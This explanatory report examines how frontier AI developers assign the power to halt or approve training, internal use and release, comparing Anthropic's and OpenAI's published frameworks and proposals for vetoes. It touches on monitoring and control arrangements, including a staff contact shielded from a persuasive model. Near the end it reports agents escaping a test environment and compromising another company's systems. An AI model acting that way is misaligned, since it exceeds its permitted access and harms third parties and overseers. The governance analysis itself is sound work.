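# Who can stop and who can approve: separate powers to halt and to proceed in frontier AI development

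## The power to stop and the power to go ahead

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training such a model can take months and uses a great deal of computing hardware. The company can then use the model internally, sell access to it or publish it for anyone to download. Each step brings some risk of serious harm. For example, a model might help an attacker break into computer systems or act in ways that its developers did not intend. Most large developers have therefore published safety frameworks, which set out the risks the company tests for and who decides whether work may continue.

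A developer has to give somebody the power to approve the next step, and somebody the power to halt work already under way. Other industries often give these powers to different people, though people tend to assume that one person holds both, since a chief executive who can order a release can presumably cancel one. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the whole factory, but does not decide what the factory builds. Before a rocket launch, mission controllers poll every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, list both among fifty older mechanisms for refusing or checking a decision, but caution that such analogies do not show that an arrangement from another field would work in AI.

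### The decisions in order

A developer first decides whether to start a training run. Training has two broad phases. The model first learns from a very large body of data (pre-training), and further training then shapes its behaviour (post-training). Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A company can decline to start either phase. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

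Continuing a training run is also a decision, though it seldom looks like one because the run goes on by default. A company can make the decision explicit by adding checkpoints. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes checkpoints for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, including one before pre-training and another between pre-training and post-training. At each, the technical team has to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe enough, and a board has to accept it by a supermajority. OpenAI moved towards the same idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

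The next stage is internal use, when staff begin to use the model for research or programming before any customer has it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with alignment tests (checks on whether the model behaves as intended) and close monitoring. Under the Hastings-Woodhouse design, the board could approve a model for some internal purposes and refuse it for others, and the team would have to return to the board before giving the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

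Release is the decision outsiders notice. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it may be the last of hundreds, and that earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make release almost inevitable. The form of release also limits what anyone can do later. A company can cut off access to a model that customers reach through its own servers, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once it has published them.

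After release, the company must keep deciding whether the model should stay available. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, cover models already deployed externally. If work has stopped at any stage, someone must also decide whether it may resume, in part or in full. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. After a separate security incident that summer, OpenAI reviewed its paused research workloads individually, resuming some under new controls and keeping others paused until further changes were made.

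### Stop orders, vetoes and defaults

In this report, a *stop order* is an instruction that ends or suspends work already under way, such as a training run or a live deployment. An *approval to proceed* is a decision required for a training run, an internal use or a release to begin or continue. A *veto* is the power to prevent something by withholding a required approval. A *restart approval* is a decision that lets stopped work resume. The *default* is what happens if nobody decides or if the people who must agree do not.

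Everyday English uses "veto" for almost any power to block. The word is Latin for "I forbid", and the Roman tribunes who used it could step in against what other officials were doing. The narrower sense is useful here because a veto and a stop order work differently. Before a release, the model stays inside the company until the required people sign, so someone with a veto can block the release by doing nothing. A training run continues unless someone stops it, so an objector has to learn of the problem, have the authority to order a halt, and reach somebody who can carry it out, all before the harm occurs.

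A stop order therefore needs some arrangements that a veto does not. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a designated point of contact, a post that senior staff would fill in rotation, so that a worried engineer would need to go through only one person to get a run halted. While on duty, that person would have no dealings with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of acting. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a related distinction between technical control, which is whether people can monitor and stop a system, and institutional control, which is whether anyone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A company can have technical control without institutional control if its off switch works but nobody has permission to use it.

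The right to give advice is neither a veto nor a stop power. When Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop a frontier system, they exclude people who can only recommend a stop, request a delay or publish their concerns. By that standard, a safety officer whose warnings the chief executive may overrule has neither power, however senior the officer is.

Companies can also make stopping the default. A dead man's handle does this on a train, which stops if the driver lets go of the lever. OpenAI adopted a partial equivalent in 2026. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unresolved doubt about an alarm therefore leads to a pause, when ordinarily the work would continue.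 The equivalent is partial because people still have to carry out the pause. As OpenAI described the arrangement in August, it had no automatic cut-off after 30 minutes.

Defaults matter just as much when several parties must agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on computer chips that would enforce agreed rules about their own use, considers having states jointly approve the rules. If every state must consent, any one of them could block the whole industry. The paper suggests this may be desirable, because AI development would then proceed only with the consent of all the major stakeholders. It also suggests a baseline set of rules that would apply where a state did not accept the new ones, but says major states are unlikely to tolerate an indefinite bar on their frontier research. A company that requires two people to agree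 on a decision also needs a written rule for what happens when they do not.

### Four designs

The table shows four ways to divide the two powers among a chief executive, a board of directors and a safety officer (a senior employee responsible for the company's safety policy). The names are only for convenience.

| Design | Who can order a stop | Who must approve going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Single decider | The chief executive | The chief executive |
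| Any can stop, all must approve | The safety officer or the chief executive, each acting alone | The safety officer and the chief executive together |
| Adviser and decider | The chief executive, after advice from the safety officer | The chief executive, after advice from the safety officer |
| Hard stop | The board only | The chief executive |

A company without any written rule is probably close to the single-decider design, since its staff ultimately report to the chief executive. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a published example of the adviser-and-decider design. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents, quotes another in which executive officers or their delegates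 make the final decision on a deployment recommendation. It gives that framework 75% for the clarity of its go/no-go decisions. The score reflects how plainly the document identifies the decision-makers, not whether anyone else can block them.

The Hastings-Woodhouse proposal is the closest worked example of "any can stop, all must approve", although it requires a supermajority of the board rather than unanimity. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, but going ahead or resuming would need the board's approval. The proposal also partly resembles the hard-stop design, because a halt would need more senior support the longer it lasted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for joint approval, by the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy. Companies mix these designs and may use different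 ones at different stages.

### A disagreement two days before a release

A hypothetical case shows why the choice matters. A developer plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday the safety officer learns that, in a test, the model broke into a simulated company network that its predecessor could not enter. The officer wants two weeks to find out whether the model's safeguards would stop a customer from using it to do the same. The chief executive has also read the result, but thinks the simulated network was unrealistically easy and wants to keep the date. The model cannot be released without the final signatures, which are due on Thursday morning.

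If the chief executive alone decides, the release goes ahead once they sign. The officer can argue against it, but the argument has no formal weight under the company's rules.

If any one decision-maker can stop a release and all must approve it, the officer prevails. The rules require the officer's signature for any release, so the chief executive can't outvote the officer. The chief executive can still change the officer's mind, perhaps by having the team repeat the test on a more realistic network by Thursday.

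In the adviser-and-decider design the chief executive prevails again, but must receive the officer's objection before signing. If the company keeps a record, it will show who overrode the warning, as Rosenbacke and colleagues want every such record to do. But suppose the officer has not finished the advice by Thursday. If the chief executive may not sign without it, the officer can hold up the release by staying silent, which is a veto in practice. If the chief executive may sign anyway, the duty to take advice means little when time is short.

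Under a hard stop, the chief executive signs off on the release, and the officer can only try to persuade the board to order a halt. The directors would have to convene, understand a technical dispute and decide within two days, or the model is released.

If nobody acts while required signatures are outstanding, the model stays unreleased under all four designs. Suppose instead that everyone whose approval the rules require signed on Monday, before the test result arrived, and that an automated system will open access to customers at nine on Thursday. Now, if nobody acts, the model is released under every design. An officer who had a veto can no longer use it, and only a stop order can prevent the release. Where any can stop, the officer can still issue one alone. With a single decider, or an adviser and a decider, only the chief executive can. Under a hard stop, even a chief executive who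 now agreed with the officer would need the board to cancel the release.

A company could guard against this by making an approval lapse whenever serious new evidence appears, much as some laws expire unless a legislature renews them. Someone would then have to decide which evidence counts as serious. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the general point that such rules move discretion to the people who define and verify the trigger, rather than removing it.

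### Two kinds of mistake

On Tuesday neither the officer nor the chief executive knows whether the test result reflects a real danger, so either could be wrong. A *wrongful approval* means going ahead with something that should have been stopped. In the invented case, the company releases the model and customers use it to break into real networks. A *wrongful stop* means stopping something that was safe enough to go ahead. The company loses two weeks, customers wait for a useful product, and the officer's staff spend time on a false alarm instead of looking for real dangers. These delays can be expensive. OpenAI wrote that its tighter security requirements in 2026 had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

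Both mistakes can occur at any stage. Resuming a training run before engineers fix the fault that stopped it is a wrongful approval, and keeping the run suspended after they fix it is a wrongful stop. Neither term implies that anyone behaved badly. A careful person can approve a release on good evidence and still be wrong, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge a decision by how people made it and what they disclosed, not by how it turned out.

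Changing who holds the power to stop changes which mistake is more likely. If the officer and the chief executive must both approve, a dangerous model is released only if both misjudge it, but a safe one is held back if either does. Making it harder to order a stop reduces wrongful stops but lets more wrongful approvals stand. Rosenbacke and colleagues see the same tension in how much evidence a stop should require, since a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets dangerous work continue. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does and whether it can be undone. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions and supermajorities for consequential ones that may be irreversible, including resuming training after a pause.

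## Who holds each power in the developers' published frameworks

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published voting thresholds of that kind. Both companies specify who approves plans to proceed, but they say much less about who may order or end a halt.

The table below compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, with version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it last updated its policy page, on 2 December. "No rule" means that the document has no provision on the point, though the company may have an unpublished internal rule.

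| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop work alone? | No rule. | No separate stop order. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions. The board may reverse them. |
| Who must approve going ahead? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). In some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. | The chief executive or designee, who normally receives advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) first but may decide without it. |
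| Who can lift a stop? | No named person. Two of the company's promises to delay work include conditions for ending the delay. | No separate rule. The chief executive's power over final decisions would seem to cover it. |
| What happens if they disagree? | No rule. | The chief executive prevails over the SAG, and the board prevails over the chief executive. |

OpenAI specifies who has the final say in a disagreement, and never gives it to the safety advisers. Anthropic's safety officer shares in the decision, but Anthropic has published no rule for resolving a deadlock.

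### The Responsible Scaling Officer's signature

Anthropic makes its main safety decisions through risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A risk report describes the dangers that the company's models pose, the measures it takes against them, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff with relevant expertise draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the RSO then review the draft and the comments. Under the policy, they make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

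The policy creates the post of RSO without naming the holder. The blogger vizierprime's essay *who elected anthropic*, from about June 2026, identifies the officer as Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, but someone else may hold the post now. Kaplan has also been the company's chief science officer. If he still holds both posts, he signs off on the risks and also has a senior role in the research that creates them.

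On an ordinary reading, joint approval gives the RSO a veto, and two other passages in the policy support this. The RSO's listed duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", and a later clause describes the chief executive and the RSO as the people whose approval a report normally needs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the policy the same way in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he lists "veto points" on big advances in capability for the CSO (Kaplan's other title), the chief executive, the board and the LTBT.

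The RSO probably does have a veto, but this is inferred from the word "and", and a chief executive determined to proceed could contest it. Anthropic never states that either of them can block the other, and the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It also leaves open who appoints the RSO and who may dismiss them, which affects whether an officer would dare to refuse.

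The veto is also limited because the approval procedure covers risk reports, which Anthropic does not issue with every model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it is already using such a model internally and determines that the model could pose much greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish one. The approval procedure does not mention these analyses. For a release between reports, the RSO would have to rely on the general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, a term the policy does not define. The RSO has some discretion here, since the officer's duties also include making judgement calls on how to interpret the policy.

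If Anthropic begins using a high-risk model internally between two risk reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment, so some check evidently happens earlier too. Beyond the RSO's general duty, the policy does not specify who must approve a model at that stage.

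If the RSO refused to approve a risk report, new plans that depend on the report would presumably wait. But the policy has no clause suspending the models the report covers, so customers would keep using them and training runs already under way would continue.

### Whether the officer can order a stop

None of the RSO's six listed duties is a power to halt work. The officer approves decisions, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, oversees how the company carries it out (including whether that work has enough resources), and handles reports that the company has broken it.

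The last of these comes closest to a stop power. If an investigation confirms a report of noncompliance, Anthropic commits to taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action", and suspending a training run might sometimes qualify. However, this is a commitment by the company, and the policy does not authorise the RSO to choose the action alone. The commitment would also not cover many cases in which someone might want to stop. For example, a model that unexpectedly breaks into a simulated network may be dangerous even if nobody has broken a rule.

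Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic lets the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT, each acting alone, require the company to obtain an outside review. Any of them can do this when a risk report covers the most capable class of model, by declaring that the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to assess the risk. The document gives none of them an equivalent power to halt a training run or a deployment. Perhaps Anthropic regards emergencies as a matter for operational procedures and the policy as a matter of periodic assessment. Even so, an RSO who wanted to end a run against the chief executive's wishes could not point to a sentence in the published policy that allows it.

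In the invented Thursday release, an Anthropic RSO could withhold a signature they had not yet given. If both people had already signed, the policy has no clause letting the RSO withdraw approval, so the RSO would have to persuade the chief executive. Anthropic has therefore adopted only the "all must approve" half of the "any can stop, all must approve" design.

There is also no rule on who approves a restart. Resuming a suspended run is a development decision, so the chief executive and the RSO would probably make it together, but that too is an inference. An RSO whose objection led to a halt could not be sure of having a say in when work resumed.

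### When the board and the trust must approve

Anthropic requires more approvals when it relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little to the risks other developers' models already pose. For example, if several rivals already sell models that can help with a certain kind of cyberattack, one more such model may change little. The argument can be sound for each company that makes it even when the combined danger is high, which is a good reason for someone other than the usual decision-makers to examine it.

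The policy has two thresholds. The lower one applies if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk analysis. The risk report must then compare the company's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and to push for regulation. The higher threshold applies if marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, and requires both the board and the LTBT to explicitly approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research organisation, describes this extra approval as necessary when a decision is "partly" based on marginal risk, which is a lower threshold than the "major role"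 in version 3.4.

This is the clearest veto in the policy, and either the board or the LTBT can use it alone. The LTBT elects most of the directors, so the two are not wholly independent, but it can refuse approval directly without first replacing any directors. If the board approves and the LTBT does not, the report lacks a required approval and the plan should not go ahead. The policy has no procedure for resolving such a split.

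The rule applies when marginal risk played a major role, but Anthropic does not assign that judgement to the board or the LTBT. Interpreting the policy is the RSO's job, so the classification probably falls to the chief executive and the RSO, whose decision would otherwise be final. They could often argue either that safeguards make the model's own risk low, which needs no further approval, or that the risk is high but mostly exists already, which does. A chief executive in a hurry has a reason to prefer the first argument. The board and the trust could notice a doubtful classification, because they receive each report with the internal comments on it, and at least 200 employees see the full text. But under the normal procedure, the board and the trust receive the report after the chief executive and the RSO have decided.

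Another gap arises because Anthropic may release a model between the risk reports that the board and the LTBT approve. If Anthropic justified such a release mainly by arguing from marginal risk, it is unclear which document the two bodies would have to approve.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic has ever used the rule. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* was the first under version 3 of the policy, and the company issued another in August. The policy's changelog, which runs to July, mentions no such approval, and neither do the notes that Anthropic (2026) published on each version up to May. This is weak evidence that the rule went unused, because both sources mainly record changes to the policy. The August report provides slightly better evidence. The headings in its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, describe the expected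 harm as low or likely to be mitigated. An argument in those absolute terms would not need approval from the board and the trust. The headings do not show whether marginal risk played a major role in assessing other dangers, such as help with making weapons.

Under version 3.2, which took effect in April 2026, the LTBT can also request an outside review of a risk report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. In a full review, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Their criticism could embarrass the company into changing course, but they cannot withhold an approval or order a halt. The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments to the policy and the board approves them. The trust is entitled only to be consulted, even on changes to its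 own role. The board could therefore remove the approval rule against the trust's wishes, although the trust's power to elect directors gives the board a reason not to.

### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and board

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the SAG first reads a report on what a new model can do and judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development as well.

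The SAG then reads a second report, on the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or recommend different conditions or stronger protections. OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as it can while still reducing the risk, which suggests that the group should propose a stop only when nothing smaller would do. The recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Appendix B, which sets out these roles, does not limit whom the chief executive may designate.

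The SAG does make some smaller decisions. It has the final word when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and it can ask for deeper testing before it gives its advice. These requests cannot force leadership to delay a release, because under Appendix B leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". In the Thursday case, an OpenAI chief executive could sign before the advice arrived. This prevents endless delay, but it also leaves the SAG without a veto if its advice is late.

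The SAG also depends on the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, which it may renew, and appoints the chair, a post that OpenAI expects to rotate. If the members disagree, the chair decides for the group. A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could overrule it and later appoint a different chair.

The board has authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. The board can therefore delay a release that the chief executive has approved. The framework does not specify how quickly the board must act, or whether a release waits while the committee reviews it.

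OpenAI has a fast-track procedure for risks of severe harm that develop quickly. The company can ask the SAG to treat a report as urgent, and the chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. The procedure speeds up the advice but gives no one a new power to stop work. It sets no deadline and has no provision for suspending work while the group deliberates or leadership is out of reach, so work continues by default in an emergency. The rules on running jobs that OpenAI announced in 2026, including the 30-minute expectation described earlier, partly fill this gap.

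On marginal risk, OpenAI sets stricter conditions than Anthropic for relaxing safeguards, but it leaves the decision to its chief executive, while Anthropic's would go to the board and the trust. OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's board could reverse the chief executive's decision, but only on its own initiative.

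### OpenAI's newer governance framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. The framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. It refers back to Appendix B for further detail on who governs deployment, so the division of powers is otherwise the same, but the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's most capable models in the European Union, also oversee severe risks for EU purposes. The framework does not state whether they could overrule the parent company's chief executive.

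Two of OpenAI's provisions come close to a stop rule. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it must record its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might cease to apply. For models under the EU's AI Act, if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the risks has been seriously undermined, it carries out a new assessment and updates its report on the model as appropriate. This is weaker than having approval lapse when the recorded conditions arise, because the model can stay in use during the new assessment.

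Under the other provision, OpenAI maintains response teams that investigate safety incidents and, if necessary, act to contain them. Containment could easily mean taking a model offline, so members of these teams may well have the power to stop a model in practice. The framework refers to a separate response plan for the procedures and does not name anyone who could order a shutdown over the chief executive's objection.

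OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, and the new version could divide these powers differently.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, covers the other large developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' safety policies as they stood in December 2025. The comparison includes whether each policy contained conditions for halting deployment or development if dangerous capabilities appeared before the company had suitable protections in place.

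| Company | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No |

The difference in the last column matters because a company that promises only to hold back deployment can keep training a model after finding that it is dangerous, and may go on using it internally. Of the twelve policies, six had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA had conditions for development only, and Cohere had neither.

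A "yes" in the table records a promise by the company, and METR's excerpts show that such promises may not specify who must act. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the danger. Someone has to judge that mitigation has failed, and a team that has spent months on the model may always have another idea to try. Amazon assigned its development team to apply safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. But that team is building the model, and applying safeguards is different from having authority to refuse a release. xAI was less definite than either company, describing thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

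METR's yes-or-no entries do not show who at these five companies can stop work without anyone else's agreement, who can lift a stop, or who prevails in a disagreement. The entries also go out of date quickly. The comparison lists Anthropic as having conditions for halting both deployment and development, based on version 2.2 of its policy, but Anthropic rewrote those commitments two months later.

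### Promises to halt without a named decision-maker

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, in February 2026, replaced this with promises that depend largely on what competitors are doing. Two of the new promises involve delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, broadly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

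The first promise applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second promise applies when there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make that kind of argument for their own models. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

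These clauses are the closest the policy comes to a rule for lifting a stop, but they do not name who decides whether their conditions are met. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it will not have enough information about its competitors to know whether a scenario applies. The promise depends on what "we" believe, and if the RSO thought the company was well ahead while the chief executive thought a rival would catch up within weeks, the policy has no rule for whose belief would count.

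Anthropic also clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it may pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, went further in November 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company believes it can build AI safely and "would stop" if it ever came to believe otherwise (Amodei, 2026). A chief executive's public statement carries weight because it would be embarrassing to abandon, but it gives no one else at the company the power to decide that it is time to stop.

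Critics have focused on what the rewrite removed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Calvin slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic would still have to delay on its own if it were clearly in the lead. But he is right about the more likely situation, in which several companies are close together and none can be sure of its position. In that case, the current policy requires Anthropic to explain its decision and, if marginal risk plays a major role, to get approval from the board and the trust, but it does not require Anthropic to stop.

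The legal status of these promises varies too. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses the statute in a separate compliance framework, which according to Calvin has no binding provisions on internal deployments. The voluntary policy contains the RSO's role in approving decisions and the requirement that some risk reports go to the board and the trust.

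## The case for making it easier to stop than to go ahead

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule that lets a safety officer or committee halt work without anyone else's approval, and some commentators think this is a mistake. OpenAI released the first beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it treated decisions to proceed and to halt the same way, since leadership made both on the safety group's advice.

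Mowshowitz wanted four groups to have a veto over risky deployments and over continuing development past a checkpoint: the technical team that tests the models, the safety advisory group, the leadership and the board. Each would also have a "big red button" to halt work at once in an emergency, until people had time to consider the matter. Mowshowitz expected the groups to use their vetoes sparingly under this "any can stop, all must approve" design, since someone can disagree with a decision without thinking it bad enough to block. OpenAI kept its advisory structure when it rewrote the framework in 2025.

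### Proposals for a veto

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, examine how an AI company could set up a committee to reduce the risks from its models. Among several options, they suggest that such a board could oversee releases and, with enough power, veto a deployment or at least delay it. They conclude that boards whose decisions bind the company would probably reduce risk more than boards that only advise.

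It is hard to make an ethics board's decisions binding. Schuett and colleagues doubt that a committee of employees can legally bind its employer, and management can disband such a committee. An outside board could sign a contract with the company, but a company that ignored the board would face only a claim for breach of contract. The contract might also let the company's directors override the board, for example if they reach the same voting majority. When they wrote, the only ethics board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. They expected many companies to resist anything similar for AI models because it would reduce the company's power.

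The record of weaker boards helps explain why people might want a binding one. Google closed an advisory council on AI a week after announcing it. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would place the power to halt further from the chief executive, with a supervisor inside each developer whom the developer could not dismiss. A fund supported by all participating developers would pay the supervisor. The supervisor could halt only the actions on a short published list: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board,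 then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. This arrangement would be slower than Mowshowitz's button but harder for the company to take away.

Some specialists in risk management would not give the safety officer a veto. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practices from industries such as banking and aviation, recommends a chief risk officer who challenges senior managers but makes no risk decisions, because advisers with their own decisions to defend would have a conflict of interest. Instead, the company specifies in advance which protections it must have once a model reaches a certain capability, and it must put development on hold if it cannot achieve them. This also makes stopping the default. However, as with Meta's promise to halt, somebody has to judge whether the conditions for stopping are met, and under this design that person is a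 senior manager.

Schuett also led an expert survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), in which respondents rated proposed practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Pausing the training of dangerous models averaged 1.61 among 51 respondents. A board risk committee averaged 1.39 and a chief risk officer 1.38, each rated by fewer than 40. The experts clearly favoured stopping dangerous work and putting someone in charge of risk, but these ratings do not show whether they would let that person overrule a chief executive.

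### Keeping the choice open

The first argument for making it easier to stop is that a company can usually reverse a decision to stop, but may not be able to reverse a decision to go ahead. Engineers can normally resume a suspended training run from a saved copy, but the company cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen. Even a model that runs only on the company's own servers can do lasting damage before the company withdraws it, for instance by helping someone build a weapon.

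Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the value of keeping a choice open when deciding whether to develop wild land while the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner can develop the land now, or leave it alone and decide again in the second period, when the uncertainty is gone. Development is permanent, so only a planner who waits can use the new information. The extra value of being able to use it is called *option value*. Fisher shows that option value is never negative and does not depend on the planner disliking risk.

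The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can publish a model's weights now or in a month, and that it considers the effects over the next two months. The model has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case each month of availability brings a benefit of 10, and a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case each month does harm of 30. A month of testing will show whether it is safe.

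If the company publishes now, each month is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, or 4 over the two months. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first month. In the second month, it publishes only if the tests show the model is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is therefore worth twice as much, even though publishing now has a positive expected value. Without the test results, the second month would be worth 2, so the option value is 8 − 2 = 6.

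The answer changes if either of two assumptions fails:

| Situation | Value of going ahead now | Value of waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| The release is permanent and the tests settle the question | 4 | 8 |
| The release is permanent and the company learns nothing | 4 | 2 |
| The company can withdraw the model after a month, and the tests settle the question | 10 | 8 |

The second row rests on Fisher's point that postponing a decision has this value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something. A safety officer who orders a stop with no plan for learning more cannot appeal to option value. The third row limits the argument further, because a company that can undo a release may do better to go ahead and watch closely. Option value therefore supports an easy veto over publishing weights or training a model that the company could not protect from theft. It gives less support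 for a veto over a small trial with trusted customers.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) apply option value to AI, arguing that restraint today preserves the option to halt later if people learn that the technology is too dangerous to develop further. In their model, people learn both by waiting and by scaling the technology up, so a complete stop would give up one source of knowledge. They recommend that a regulator cap how fast a developer may scale and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. With hindsight, they think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in early June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts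 AI models.

### Pressure to approve

Option value gives a careful decision-maker a reason to wait, but the people who decide may not weigh benefits and harms evenly. A developer collects much of the revenue from a successful release, while other people bear much of the harm from a bad one. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm may capture a disproportionate share of the gains or may not count all the harm to society. Such a firm can take more risk than the public would want even if it estimates the danger correctly.

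A developer may also misjudge the danger. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that senior managers are likely to put deadlines and performance targets ahead of safety without an independent person to challenge them. Bad news also tends not to reach the leadership, because managers at each level have reasons to report good news. The leadership can then systematically underestimate the risk even if nobody intends to mislead it.

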